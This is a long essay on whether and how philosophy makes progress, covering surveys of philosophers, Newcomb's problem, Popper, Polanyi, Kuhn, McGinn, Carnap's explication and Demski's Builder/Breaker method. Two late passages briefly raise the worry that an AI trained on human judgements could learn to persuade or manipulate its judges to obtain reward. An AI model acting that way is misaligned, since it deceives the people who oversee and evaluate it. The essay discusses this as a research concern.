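Proofs begin with axioms that nearly every mathematician accepts, and experiments with observations that other laboratories can repeat. But Chalmers argues that philosophical arguments for strong conclusions nearly always include a premise that an opponent can deny without giving up much. Someone who dislikes the conclusion works out which premise to reject and ends up with a more sophisticated version of her old view. The dispute over whether a starving bacterium fails by its own standard is an example.

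Arguments are better at eliminating views than at establishing them. Suppose a man reads the correct time from a clock that, unknown to him, stopped exactly twelve hours ago. His belief is true, and he has good reason to hold it, but most people would say he doesn't know the time. Such cases seem to show that knowledge is not simply justified true belief, and Chalmers cites this as a thesis on which philosophers have largely converged. Even here the agreement may be weaker than he supposed, since 24% of those who answered a question about the analysis of knowledge in the 2020 survey accepted or leaned towards justified true belief.

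Impressions of which views have died out can also be wrong. Kaufman described functionalism, which defines mental states by what they do instead of what they are made of, as a dead view that excitement about AI had revived. But it was already the most popular theory of consciousness in the survey in 2020, with 33%, before ChatGPT was released.

Chalmers thinks several explanations for why philosophers lack shared premises may each be partly right. In some areas there may be no truth to converge on. In others people use the same word for different things, as Sultan and DiFrisco do with "agency", though a real disagreement often remains after they sort out the words. Philosophical claims are remote from data, but so are claims about the distant past and most of pure mathematics. Philosophers may also gain more than scientists do by disagreeing, but Chalmers finds it hard to believe that this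 explains the whole difference between the human genome project and the mind–body problem.

Some philosophical questions might resist agreement because of human psychology, or because evolution never selected for philosophical ability. Colin McGinn argues that some of them are beyond human minds. But evolution presumably never selected for abstract mathematics either, and mathematicians still reach agreement. David Chalmers concludes that nobody yet knows what distinguishes the questions that resist agreement.

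That gap is a problem for anyone who wants to pursue such questions deliberately, because the explanations call for different remedies. Better definitions would help if the dispute is verbal, and different incentives would help if philosophers are rewarded for disagreeing. If there is no truth to find, it makes sense to stop pursuing the question.

### Whether agreement is worth having

Agreement is a useful sign of progress only if people tend to agree on what is true. Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, doubts that philosophers do. She starts from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of three voters will be right about 65% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98% of the time. But if each voter has only a 40% chance of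 being right, the majority of 101 will be right about 2% of the time, so a larger group helps only if its members are, on average, better than chance.

Smith thinks philosophers are independent enough for the theorem to apply, since they rarely adopt a view just because somebody else holds it. She is more worried about their competence. In a 1979 experiment, people who supported or opposed the death penalty read two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each side found the study that favoured its own view more convincing. Intelligence doesn't seem to protect people against this bias, and Smith argues that philosophy has fewer ways of correcting it than other disciplines. She concludes that on many philosophical questions we have no good reason to think the average philosopher does better than chance, so the fact that most philosophers hold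 a view gives us no reason to accept it.

If she is right, the surveys show less than either pessimists or optimists suppose. But her argument suggests a better sign of progress. People who are biased towards what they already believe give up views reluctantly, so it is stronger evidence of progress when a committed opponent changes her mind than when a new recruit agrees. Counting such changes of mind would therefore be more informative than counting how many people hold each view. The two surveys are not very encouraging by this measure, since the views of people who took both hardly changed overall.

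In *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, Stoljar argues that philosophers have solved more problems than they realise, because they give new problems the names of old ones. Descartes, for example, argued that mind and matter are distinct because he believed he understood both clearly enough to see that neither was a form of the other. He identified matter with extension in space, which geometry had made clear to him. Later scientists and philosophers decided that matter is something that fills space, but they did not claim to understand clearly what that something is, so Descartes's argument lost a premise it needed. In Stoljar's view, this solved Descartes's problem, and people who discuss consciousness and materialism today are working on a different one.

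Stoljar treats Hume's problem of induction similarly. Every emerald anyone has examined has been green, but it doesn't follow logically that all emeralds are green. On Stoljar's reading, Hume concluded that the inference is irrational because he assumed that good reasons must logically guarantee their conclusions. Most philosophers now reject that assumption.

Both problems consist of three claims that seem true but cannot all be true. One of the three sets a limit on what can be true or reasonable to believe, and people solve the problem when they give up that limit. Cantor similarly solved Galileo's puzzle about the square numbers by giving up the rule that a whole is always larger than its part.

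One objection is that Hume's problem may survive without the assumption Stoljar says he made. Many readers think Hume also considered reasoning from probability and rejected it as circular, since it assumes that the future will resemble the past. Another objection is that problems are easy to solve in this sense, because any problem that rests on a mistake is solved once people stop making it. Cantor's solution also led to new theorems, while the discovery that matter is not extension left people with less idea than before of how matter could think. Stoljar answers that giving up a limit opens new possibilities, and that philosophers can describe consciousness better than they once could. Most of them now agree, for instance, that many conscious states involve being aware of properties.

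Keren argues in *Disagreement, Progress, and the Goal of Philosophy* that the comparison with science assumes the wrong goal. If philosophy has a primary goal, he says, it is to understand philosophical problems rather than to know the answers to them. If an infallible source told every philosopher that free will is compatible with determinism and said nothing more, they would all agree on a true answer but understand free will no better. On Keren's view, philosophers who continue to disagree may still be making good progress, because they may understand the problem much better than their predecessors did.

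In the 2020 survey, 56% chose understanding as a main aim of philosophy and 42% chose truth or knowledge, with some choosing both. Chalmers agrees that philosophers have come to understand their questions much better, but thinks settling for this means aiming lower. Understanding is also hard to judge, because people can feel that they understand something when they don't. One check is whether a concept helps people who learn it avoid mistakes that experts used to make, as Soares's example of infinity does.

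In the draft paper *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, Helton (2022) questions whether convergence is desirable. She imagines a large and long-lived community of philosophers who agree on all the central questions and argue only about details. They might all accept that free will is compatible with determinism but disagree about why. Helton thinks something has gone wrong in this community, whereas one that never settles anything might be flourishing. She concludes that either convergence is a sign of a defect, at least in some areas of philosophy, or our present methods are too crude to produce philosophical knowledge, however long we use them.

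The imagined community seems dogmatic partly because we aren't told how its members came to agree. If they had made a discovery as clear as Cantor's, their agreement would be less suspicious. Helton could reply that nobody can describe how philosophers would make such a discovery with their present methods, but this reply would support the second half of her conclusion, and people who want to understand agency would then need to improve their methods first.

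Agreement might also be easier to find within small research communities. In *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026), the philosopher Lewis Ross argues that we should look for progress there instead of in the profession as a whole. He suggests that, in a sense, these communities may already have answered many of the big questions. This would help explain why philosophers divide their labour so finely even though most publications seem to increase disagreement.

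In research on agency, those who accept Kenton and colleagues' definition can work out which parts of a system count as an agent, and those who accept Barandiaran and colleagues' definition can ask whether the simplest cells meet its conditions. Both groups can make progress by their own standards. But they disagree about whether a bacterium's own organisation is essential to its being an agent, so if they are talking about the same thing, they cannot both be right. Small groups also tend to attract people who already agree and lose those who don't, so they can reach agreement without discovering anything.

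### When nobody can check the answer

Newcomb's problem, another question in both surveys, shows how hard it can be to find a test that both sides accept. A woman may take two boxes or only the second. The first contains £1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put £1 million in the second if it predicted that she would take only that one, and has otherwise left it empty.

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. By the expected utility formula given earlier, taking one box is worth 0.99 × £1,000,000 = £990,000, and taking both is worth 0.99 × £1,000 + 0.01 × £1,001,000 = £11,000. So it seems she should take one box. But the £1,000,000 is already either in the second box or not, and her choice can't change that. Whatever that box contains, she will be £1,000 richer if she takes both than if she takes one.

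In 2009, 31% of the philosophers favoured taking two boxes and 21% favoured taking one, while nearly half gave some other answer. By the measure used above, agreement among those who took a side was about 0.04, barely better than chance. Running the experiment would not settle the disagreement, because both sides expect that people who take one box would usually leave with more money. Defenders of taking two boxes say that the predictor rewards irrational people. The dispute is about what makes a choice rational, which is a conceptual question about agents.

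Mathematicians have an unusually good way of checking answers. They can write a proof in a formal language and give it to a program called a proof checker, which confirms that each step follows by a permitted rule from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps. The result is the same whether a famous mathematician or an AI system wrote the proof. But a proof checker cannot determine whether the definitions are good ones. It will accept a proof that 8 + ∞ = ∞ if we define size by pairing, and a proof that 8 + ∞ ≠ ∞ if we define size as numerosity.

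This difference is central to the argument about using AI for philosophy. Kaufman reports that enthusiasts ask whether anyone would care how researchers discovered a cure for cancer, as long as it worked. He replies that philosophy will never accumulate truths and is closer to literature, so it matters who the ideas come from. Even if he is wrong about that, the comparison has a problem, because doctors can tell whether a cure works by seeing whether patients recover, but nobody has a similar test for a theory of agency.

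A. B. Jimenez-Cordero, responding to Kaufman, argued that AI could help even if philosophy never accumulates truths. Philosophers do accumulate results about arguments. They know, for example, that behaviourism, which equates pain with a disposition to behave in certain ways, has trouble accounting for Hilary Putnam's imaginary "super-spartans", who feel pain but never show it. Much of the work is trying objections to a theory until one succeeds, then looking for a version that survives. Jimenez-Cordero expects AI to become very good at this, and compares it to how AI systems recently found mathematical results by persistently trying standard techniques.

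The comparison with mathematics holds for finding objections but is weaker for judging them. An AI system that tries thousands of techniques on a theorem can stop when a proof checker accepts a proof. If it produces thousands of objections to a definition of agency, somebody still has to decide which succeed, and a defender of the definition can often deny a premise without giving up much. The same problem affects training, because developers can automatically reward a correct proof but must rely on the judgement of people or other AI systems to reward a philosophical argument. A system trained on those judgements might learn to persuade its judges rather than to be right.

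Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with the computer engineer Wei Dai, discusses this worry. It covers whether we must solve "metaphilosophy", the question of what good philosophical reasoning is, before we can trust AI systems on very important questions, and whether their wisdom will inevitably lag behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. Dai has argued elsewhere that we understand how science works much better than how philosophy works. If he is right, people might not notice such a lag, because they would have no reliable way to measure it.

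One proposed way around the problem is to train AI systems to reason well on questions whose answers people can check, and then trust the same habits of reasoning on questions whose answers they can't. A Forethought essay defends a version of this. Its author concedes that the right ways of reasoning may differ between the two kinds of question, but thinks the approach gets about as close to the right answers as we can. Newcomb's problem shows why the concession matters, since people who agree on all the mathematics still disagree about whether to take one box or both.

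Carlsmith sets a different standard in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, where he wants AI systems to reason about philosophical questions in ways that humans would endorse on reflection. He expects these systems to face questions that humans cannot answer for them, such as what counts as honesty or harm in situations unlike any that people have met. He allows that the results may depend on what humans happen to be like. Someone can apply this standard without knowing the objectively correct answer, but they still have to judge what people would endorse after reflecting well, and they may have the biases that worry Smith.

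Researchers can sometimes judge progress better by choosing test cases before they have a theory to defend, as some consciousness researchers do when rival theorists agree in advance which results would count against each theory. Most people who disagree about agency would accept that, for someone with five seconds to estimate the probability that 8,051 is prime, 0.4 is a better answer than 0.9. A theory of bounded reasoners that implied this, and gave equally sensible answers in cases its authors had not considered, would be an advance that both Ngo and Wyeth could recognise. A proof checker could confirm that the answers followed from the theory. The thermostat cannot serve as such a test because researchers disagree about which answer a good theory should give.

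## Arguments that conceptual discovery cannot be planned

Anyone who chooses test cases for a theory of agency in advance assumes that people can know something about the right answer before they have it. Plato's *Meno* contains an argument that they can't. After Socrates finds fault with each of Meno's answers about what virtue is and proposes that they keep looking, Meno asks how Socrates will look for something when he doesn't know at all what it is, and how he would recognise it if he found it. As Haslanger explains in *Meno and the Paradox of Inquiry*, Socrates restates this as a dilemma. A person cannot search for what she knows, because she already has it, or for what she doesn't know, because she doesn't know what to look for.

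If the argument were sound, nobody could choose a foundational question as a goal, and methods and organisations for answering it would be useless. But Meno's worry about recognition applies equally to someone who finds the answer by luck, so the argument doesn't support waiting for the right idea to turn up.

The weak premise in Meno's argument is that someone who lacks an answer knows nothing that would help her recognise it. Later in the dialogue, Socrates asks a boy who has never studied geometry to find a square with twice the area of one whose sides are two feet long. The first square has an area of four square feet, so the new one must have eight. The boy tries sides of four feet, which gives sixteen, and then three feet, which gives nine. He can tell that both are wrong, although he doesn't yet know the right length. Socrates then draws the diagonal of the first square. It cuts the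 square into two equal triangles, and a square built on the diagonal contains four of them, so its area is eight. Plato took this as evidence that the soul remembers truths from before birth. A simpler explanation is that the boy knew the area had to be eight square feet and could check each attempt against that.

The diagonal is √8 feet long (about 2.83), and no fraction equals √8 exactly. Someone who knew only whole numbers and fractions could describe a number whose square is 8 without having any number that fit the description. People can sometimes use their existing concepts to say what a new one must do.

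Foundational questions rarely come with a condition as clear as "eight square feet", and the conditions people propose may be confused. Around 1902 the French mathematician Henri Lebesgue wanted to extend length from intervals to more complicated collections of points on a line. He wrote down three conditions that a good definition should satisfy: the interval from 0 to 1 should have length 1, moving a collection should not change its length, and the lengths of a sequence of separate pieces should add up to the length of the whole. Lebesgue found a definition that satisfied these conditions for nearly every collection that mathematicians use.

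In 1905 Giuseppe Vitali showed that, given the axiom of choice, which most mathematicians accept, no definition of length can satisfy Lebesgue's conditions for every collection of points. One version of his argument cuts a circle of length 1 into an infinite sequence of pieces that are rotated copies of one another. The pieces must all have the same length. If that length is 0, the circle's length is 0, and if it is more than 0, the circle's length is infinite, so it cannot be 1 in either case. Mathematicians kept Lebesgue's conditions and accepted that some collections have no length. The conditions had guided his search even though they could not be met in full.

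Researchers could start on agency in the same way, with test cases such as the bet on 8,051. They would find it harder than Lebesgue did, because they agree on fewer conditions. Meno's question still applies where rival researchers cannot name a condition they all accept.

### Predicting an answer and aiming at a question

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1957 that no rational or scientific method can predict the course of human history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and no such method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his outline of the argument. He thought these methods could not predict the growth of scientific knowledge because predicting a discovery in full would mean already having it. Someone in 1870 who predicted that Cantor would prove that there are more points on a line than whole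 numbers, and who included the proof, would have made the discovery before him. Popper thought that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a machine, could predict its own future results.

This rules out organising research around a schedule of the concepts it will produce, but not choosing a question or following a method. Biologists began the Human Genome Project in 1990, planned to finish in fifteen years, and had an essentially complete sequence in 2003. When they started, they knew the answer would be a string of about three billion letters, each one of four, but they didn't know the order.

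Popper's defenders can say that this project needed more data and cheaper machines rather than a new concept. That is why the biologists could forecast a date and Lebesgue could not have. But Lebesgue could still pursue his question deliberately, because doing so requires only a question and some way of judging answers to it. Popper's argument is a reason to doubt that MIRI could know whether it would resolve its confusions in time, but not a reason to think it was wrong to try.

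Popper mainly argued against theories, such as Marxism, that claim to predict the course of history. *Historical Laws*, a review of his book, complains that he constructed this opposing view selectively. The essay *The Social Function of Science* (1938), by the crystallographer and Marxist J. D. Bernal, gives the complaint some support. Bernal wanted to plan science even though he wrote that society would take on "strictly unpredictable forms" once the struggles of his own time were over.

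### Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle

Bernal thought people credited discoveries to genius and considered it almost impious to explain them. He wanted a well-funded drive to find the causes of disease, and he expected science to give people conscious control over the whole of social life. In 1943 he told a London conference that the war had taught scientists how to work rapidly and effectively for the first time. Yet he wrote that scientists work together willingly for a common purpose and that "Not orders, but advice, determine action." He did not imagine officials telling them what to discover.

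In *The Republic of Science* (1962), Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had turned to philosophy, called the aim of guiding science towards social benefit impossible and even nonsensical. He compared science to a huge jigsaw puzzle that a team must finish as fast as possible. If ten helpers divide 1,000 pieces at random, about nine in ten of the pairs that fit together will be split between two people, so working separately is hopeless. The helpers do much better if they work in sight of one another, so that whenever one fits a piece, the others can look for the next step it makes possible. Scientists do this by reading one another's published results.

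Polanyi argued that central direction would bring science virtually to a standstill. He reasoned that nobody knows the final result in advance, so the work can only advance step by step, and the best person to choose each step is whoever knows that part of the problem best. In his view, a director would replace the researchers' judgement with his own, so the team could achieve no more than he could alone.

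Polanyi also described an attempt at planning that he had seen. In 1945 the committee that distributed government money to British universities asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects. Polanyi helped to compile the chemistry list, which he found vague and trivial. A year later the Society recommended seven new schools of research to the universities, with no noticeable effect. One was to be a strong school of analytical chemistry, but nobody at Manchester, where Polanyi was a professor of chemistry, mentioned it to him. He thought universities should simply appoint the best people they could find. Manchester had done this with four physicists in a row, including Ernest Rutherford, and each had brought a subject that was then rare.

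The episode is weak evidence for Polanyi's claim that the Royal Society had in effect proved central coordination to be impossible. He had opposed the survey from the start, and because universities ignored the list, the episode shows little about what would have happened if they had followed it.

Another of his stories has a similar problem. In January 1945 a BBC programme asked Polanyi and Bertrand Russell what practical uses relativity might have, and neither could think of any. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Polanyi is right that Einstein could not have had the bomb in mind when he began his work. But when Polanyi and Russell spoke on the radio, thousands of people were already building it in secret under central direction. They were using physics that others had discovered, and Polanyi explicitly set aside work in government and industrial laboratories.

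The weakest premise is the one about the director, because someone can organise a team without placing the pieces for it. Somebody chose the puzzle, hired the helpers and put them around one table. A foundation can likewise choose a subject, pay people to work on it and leave the steps to them, much as the Rockefeller Foundation did in biology in the 1930s. Polanyi wanted grants to favour the most promising scientists and subjects, as judged by other scientists. So his argument counts against having a central authority decide each step, but it doesn't rule out scientists choosing a foundational question and a method for pursuing it.

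The puzzle analogy is also hard to apply to agency because everyone working on a jigsaw puzzle can see when a piece fits. Polanyi thought that scientists share standards because their areas of competence overlap, so that a physicist can judge some chemistry and a chemist some biology. But researchers who define agency differently often disagree about whether a result is an advance at all, so they cannot easily adjust to one another's results. Adding one piece at a time also won't work if some concepts have to change together. Undirected work may therefore do worse on foundational questions than it does in established sciences, though this doesn't show that a plan would do better.

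### Counting what directed research produced

In the 1960s two American agencies tried to measure where useful discoveries come from. The Department of Defense's Project Hindsight identified about 700 pieces of research and development that had made 20 weapons systems possible, of which only 0.3% were undirected science. The National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, then sponsored TRACES. This study followed five innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the video recorder, back through 341 events, and classified about 70% of those events as research done without regard to any application.

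Much of the difference comes from the periods covered, which were roughly twenty years for Hindsight and about fifty for TRACES. A longer period will usually include more basic science. Each agency's result also favored its own budget.

Even if they had agreed, they could not have shown which kind of research is more productive, because both started from successes and left out work that led nowhere. For example, if 900 undirected projects produced 70 useful results and 100 directed projects produced 30, the directed projects would have produced fewer results but succeeded nearly four times as often.

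The economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso used a better design in 2011. They compared 73 biomedical scientists appointed as investigators by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists who had won early-career prizes. The institute supports people rather than projects, and lets them change direction and survive early failures. The comparison group relied mostly on government grants, which are shorter and tied more closely to a proposed project. The economists estimated that an appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number in the most-cited 1% by 96%. The investigators also published more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work.

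This result supports Polanyi's view that scientists should choose their own steps. But the institute did not appoint people at random, and its investigators also received generous funding and prestige, so freedom may explain only part of the difference. Citations are also a poor measure of conceptual progress. Both groups worked in a field their funders had deliberately chosen to support, so the comparison cannot show whether funders should choose foundational questions.

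### Where surprises come from

People often defend undirected research by saying that it produces more surprises. Alexander Fleming, for example, found penicillin after noticing by accident what a mould did to his bacteria. Bedessem and Ruphy (2016), in *Serendipity*, point out that freedom to follow up a surprise helps only people who encounter one, and argue that applied scientists encounter more. Scientists doing pure research isolate what they study from outside influences, which also keeps out unknown causes. Physicists designed equipment to find the Higgs boson, which theory had predicted in 1964, so finding it in 2012 was little surprise.

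Pure scientists also tend to prefer theories that explain a great deal, and are understandably reluctant to give them up. According to the dominant theory of cancer, the disease begins with mutations at particular points in the genome. When researchers found large-scale disorder in the genomes of tumours, they added the assumption that cancer cells are genetically unstable to begin with. Early radiotherapists, who had no general theory of cancer to protect, tried many doses and schedules and developed several local explanations of why X-rays worked.

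Bedessem and Ruphy rely on cases and general features of research, not on a count of unexpected discoveries, and one of their cases supports the opposing view. Scientists discovered the cancer drug cisplatin while studying how electric fields affect bacterial growth. Their argument still shows that unpredictability alone is no reason to leave research undirected. In a later paper, *Scientific autonomy and the unpredictability of scientific inquiry* (2019), they recommended focusing less on who sets the research agenda and more on whether research is organised flexibly.

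Kuhn gave nearly the opposite account of surprise. He thought that scientists with a paradigm spend most of their time on routine problems, trying to make the paradigm fit nature more exactly rather than to replace it. In doing so, they find where it doesn't fit. Nobody would have noticed the unexplained part of Mercury's shift, about 43 seconds of arc (roughly a hundredth of a degree) per century, without centuries of routine calculation. If an anomaly resists every attempt at repair, scientists may lose confidence in the paradigm and eventually adopt another, but only when somebody has one to offer. Nobody can bring this about by deciding to look for a new paradigm, because nobody can tell what is wrong with the old one before the anomalies appear.

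If Kuhn is right, people cannot usefully aim for a new paradigm. They can still organise the routine work that exposes anomalies and decide to study an anomaly once it appears, as Ngo recommends for agency.

Kuhn's critics attacked his contrast between routine work and revolution. In *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970, edited by Lakatos and Musgrave), John Watkins argued that a new paradigm takes years to work out, so somebody must be thinking heretically while the old one still dominates. Stephen Toulmin doubted that the contrast was sharp, arguing that scientists make smaller conceptual changes all the time.

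Darwin's work is a good test of whether revolutions come from people who were looking for them. He collected many of his puzzling specimens on the *Beagle*, before he believed that species change, so the anomalies came from more routine work, as Kuhn would expect. But in July 1837 he began a notebook on how species might change into one another. He had the idea of natural selection the following year and spent two decades testing it before he published. No crisis among biologists prompted him, since most were content to regard species as fixed.

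Routine work could take a very long time to produce anomalies in the study of agency, because researchers share few expectations that a result could violate. Ngo's paradigm, expected utility maximisation, provides some shared expectations, but researchers who study bacteria have little reason to accept it.

### Concepts that human minds may lack

All these arguments allow that a better concept exists and that somebody might find it. Colin McGinn denies this for the connection between consciousness and the brain. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if that mind's ways of forming concepts cannot give it a grasp of the property. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron. Electrons are still real, and a monkey's ignorance doesn't make them mysterious in themselves. He thinks humans are closed in the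 same way to whatever natural property of the brain makes it conscious.

He considers two ways we might find this property. The first is introspection, which acquaints us with pain or the look of yellow but not with how these depend on the brain. The second is studying the brain. We perceive the brain as an object in space with parts of various shapes and sizes, and he thinks nothing of that kind could help us understand why the brain is conscious.

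Scientists often posit things they cannot see, but McGinn argues that this won't help them explain consciousness, because the concepts they introduce resemble the things they are trying to explain. They arrived at molecules, for instance, by imagining much smaller versions of ordinary objects. In his view, explaining physical observations of the brain will require only more physical concepts, so scientists will never arrive at the property that accounts for consciousness.

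The claim that new concepts must resemble the observations behind them is the easiest to dispute. Physicists describe a pair of electrons with a wave in six-dimensional space, which is not a smaller version of anything they have seen. McGinn himself says that mathematical concepts seem to depend on neither perception nor introspection. He then imagines a very different mind, perhaps God's, that formed all its concepts without relying on either and could solve the problem. But humans already have this ability to some degree and use it in physics.

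McGinn could answer that physicists introduced their strange wave to explain physical observations, and that consciousness is not something we physically observe in a brain. That is true if we study only the brain, but scientists can also ask people what they experience while measuring their brains, and look for a theory that explains how the reports and the measurements vary together. McGinn considers introspection and observation separately, and says much less about what people might infer from combining them.

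Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, accuse McGinn of confusing two senses of "understanding". In one sense, people understand something when they can represent it accurately. In the other, they understand a theory when they grasp it intuitively, even if it is false. Someone can understand how the sun circles the earth in Ptolemy's astronomy, for example. People might also have a true theory that never makes intuitive sense to them. Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn's descriptions of bafflement show at most that we will never find the true theory of consciousness intuitive, not that we can't state it.

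This reply works well against the parts of his case that rest on what we find intelligible, but less well against his claim about how people form concepts, which implies that they could not even state the theory. The reply also affects how researchers should judge conceptual work, since a theory that baffles people might still be true.

If McGinn is right, neither waiting nor any kind of deliberate pursuit can answer the questions to which our minds are closed, but this conclusion doesn't extend to other questions. According to Vlerick and Boudry, he later applied his view to further topics, including free will, meaning and the self. Some questions about agents might therefore be affected, but nobody has offered a comparable argument about topics such as reasoning with limited time.

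McGinn accepts that a long record of failure is suggestive but not conclusive. In the seventeenth century, John Locke argued that human faculties could never reveal the true nature of matter, and he compared explaining solidity to talking a blind man into seeing. McGinn concedes that Locke now looks wrong. People learned this only because they kept studying matter.

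## Methods for revising confused concepts

Scientists learned things about matter that Locke thought nobody could learn, but they had no written procedure for replacing faulty concepts. Several philosophers and AI safety researchers have since tried to write one. The best known is explication, which Rudolf Carnap described most fully in 1950. It involves replacing a vague concept with a more exact one that can be used for the same purposes.

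### Replacing one concept with another

Carnap's simplest example is "fish". The everyday word once covered whales, which suited fishmongers but not biologists. The method has two phases, as Brun explains in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (2015). The researcher first identifies the old concept as clearly as possible by listing cases where it does and doesn't apply and by separating different uses of the same word. Alfred Tarski, for instance, defined truth for sentences and ignored the kind of truth in "true friend". The researcher then states rules for a new concept in the terms of the theory that needs it. The biologists' new fish was, roughly, a cold-blooded vertebrate that lives in water. (This is a simplification, since it would let in sea turtles.)

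Carnap judged the result by four criteria, each a matter of degree. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it where it matters, and it should be more exact. It should also be fruitful, meaning that people can use it to state many general laws. If several candidates did well on these three, Carnap preferred the simplest. Excluding whales made the biologists' concept of fish less similar to the everyday one but more fruitful. Whales breathe with lungs and suckle their young, so many general statements about how fish breathe and breed would be false if whales counted as fish.

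The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives the example of a similar trade astronomers made in 2006. They defined a planet as a body that orbits the sun, is massive enough to be nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This definition excluded Pluto but kept the other eight planets.

Carnap's own work on confirmation shows how the method can solve a puzzle. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and reports that the first landed heads. The report raises the probability that both landed heads from 1/4 to 1/2, so it seems to confirm that both did. It also seems that evidence that confirms a claim confirms whatever follows from it, and if both coins landed heads, the second did. Together, these assumptions imply that the report about the first coin confirms that the second landed heads, which is absurd because neither coin affects the other. In 1945, Carl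 Hempel showed that plausible rules about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other.

Carnap found that people were using one word for two concepts. Evidence E absolutely confirms a hypothesis H if P(H | E), the probability of H given E, is above some threshold, such as 0.9. It incrementally confirms H if it makes H more probable than before:

P(H | E) > P(H)

The report incrementally confirms that both coins landed heads, since it raises the probability from 1/4 to 1/2. But the rule that evidence for a claim also confirms whatever follows from it holds only for absolute confirmation. If it is more than 90% likely that both coins landed heads, it must be more than 90% likely that the second did. The report doesn't incrementally confirm that the second coin landed heads, because the probability of that stays at 1/2. The argument uses one concept of confirmation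 in its first step and the other in its last, much as the old notion of size combined two tests that give different answers for infinite collections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, counts the separation of the two concepts among the success stories of the philosophy of science. Carnap had mixed them up in parts of his book's first edition.

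P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one doesn't solve a philosophical problem about the everyday concept and only serves "to change the subject". For example, a woman who wonders whether she could have acted differently last night might learn nothing from a definition of freedom that physicists find useful. Carnap replied that many philosophical problems arise from the imprecision of ordinary language, so if a problem disappears when people use a clearer language, it was never a real problem. He also denied that ordinary language has any special authority, since people could have grown up speaking a very different one.

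Carnap's reply works well for the coins, because we can point to the step where the meaning changed. It is less convincing where nobody has found such a step, since the problem might be real and the new language unable to express it. Strawson also argued that showing a replacement is worthwhile requires relating it to the old concept. A rough grasp of the old concept may be enough for this, although it seems to require an exact one, which would make the replacement unnecessary. For example, people could tell a whale from a herring long before they could define either.

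W. V. Quine proposed judging a replacement for a concept by whether it does what we need the original to do. Mathematicians use ordered pairs such as (1, 2), and they need only that two pairs are equal exactly when their first members match and their second members match. Kazimierz Kuratowski defined (x, y) as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. On this definition (1, 2) is {{1}, {1, 2}} and (2, 1) is {{2}, {1, 2}}, which are different sets because only the first contains {1}. Other definitions would work as well, and using this one doesn't require believing that ordered pairs were these sets all along. The test is harder to apply to agency because researchers disagree about what they need the concept to do.

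### Explaining why people ask

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks that people can define a concept precisely, or prove that it is meaningless, and remain as confused as before. In *Dissolving the Question* (2008) he discusses whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. Both sides expect the air to vibrate and nobody to hear it, so they don't disagree about the facts, and Yudkowsky wants to know why they argue anyway.

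He suggests imagining a network in which a central unit for "sound" is connected to other units, such as one for vibrating air and one for somebody hearing something. Vibrations and hearing usually go together, so the central unit is a useful shortcut. When a tree falls in a forest with nobody there, the vibration unit is on and the hearing unit is off. Every factual question has an answer, but nothing determines whether the central unit should be on. A person with such a network would feel that a question remained.

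Yudkowsky applies the same approach to free will. In *Righting a Wrong Question* he replaces "Why do I have free will?" with "Why do I think I have free will?", because the second question has an answer whether or not free will exists. He asks readers to describe, step by step and without taking a side, the thinking that produces the debate. Saying that ancestors who believed in free will had more children isn't enough, because it doesn't explain how the belief arises in anyone's head. His own answer, in *Thou Art Physics*, begins with how many people seem to picture the problem: "me" and "physics" are separate causes that compete to determine the future, so whatever physics determines is beyond their control. But a person's deliberation is itself a physical process, so physics determines what she does partly through her deliberation.

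Explaining why people ask a question doesn't show that it has no answer. Psychologists might explain why someone wonders whether 8,051 is prime, but the number would still equal 83 × 97 and so not be prime. Dissolving a question therefore also requires showing that nothing remains to be discovered. This is easy for the question of whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it, but harder for free will, since philosophers who agree that deliberation is physical still disagree about whether anyone deserves blame.

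Yudkowsky's test for having finished is that no feeling of an unanswered question remains. He accepts that people can think they have finished when they haven't, but treats any lingering dissatisfaction as a sign that there is more to do. That sign can be misleading too. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equally long lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has measured them. If Vlerick and Boudry are right that a true theory of consciousness might never feel intuitive, a correct answer could similarly leave people dissatisfied.

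### Proposals and counterexamples

In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski describes a way to find out which concepts need work. A Builder proposes a plan for avoiding catastrophe and states the assumptions behind it. A Breaker then looks for a plausible case in which an assumption is false, or in which all the assumptions hold but the plan still fails. One person can play both roles. For example, the Builder might suggest training an AI by rewarding good behaviour. The Breaker answers that the same rewards could also produce an AI whose goal is to obtain rewards, perhaps by manipulating the people who give them. The Breaker only needs to show that the rewards alone can't rule this out, not that it will happen.

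Demski regards the exchange as cooperative. Good counterexamples rule out many similar plans at once, and as the plans improve, the objections become more technical. If the players repeatedly cannot judge a plan because a word such as "agent" or "values" is unclear, that word needs clarifying. Carnap likewise thought that a concept needs explication only when it is too vague for the purpose at hand.

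A commenter worried that researchers would treat each speculative danger as established and end up considering only a few strange plans. The commenter preferred to investigate, partly by experiment, when a danger is real. Demski answered that the Builder can make that kind of argument, and that players who get stuck should return to plans they had set aside. His answer defends the rules of the game, but the commenter was complaining about how people tend to play it.

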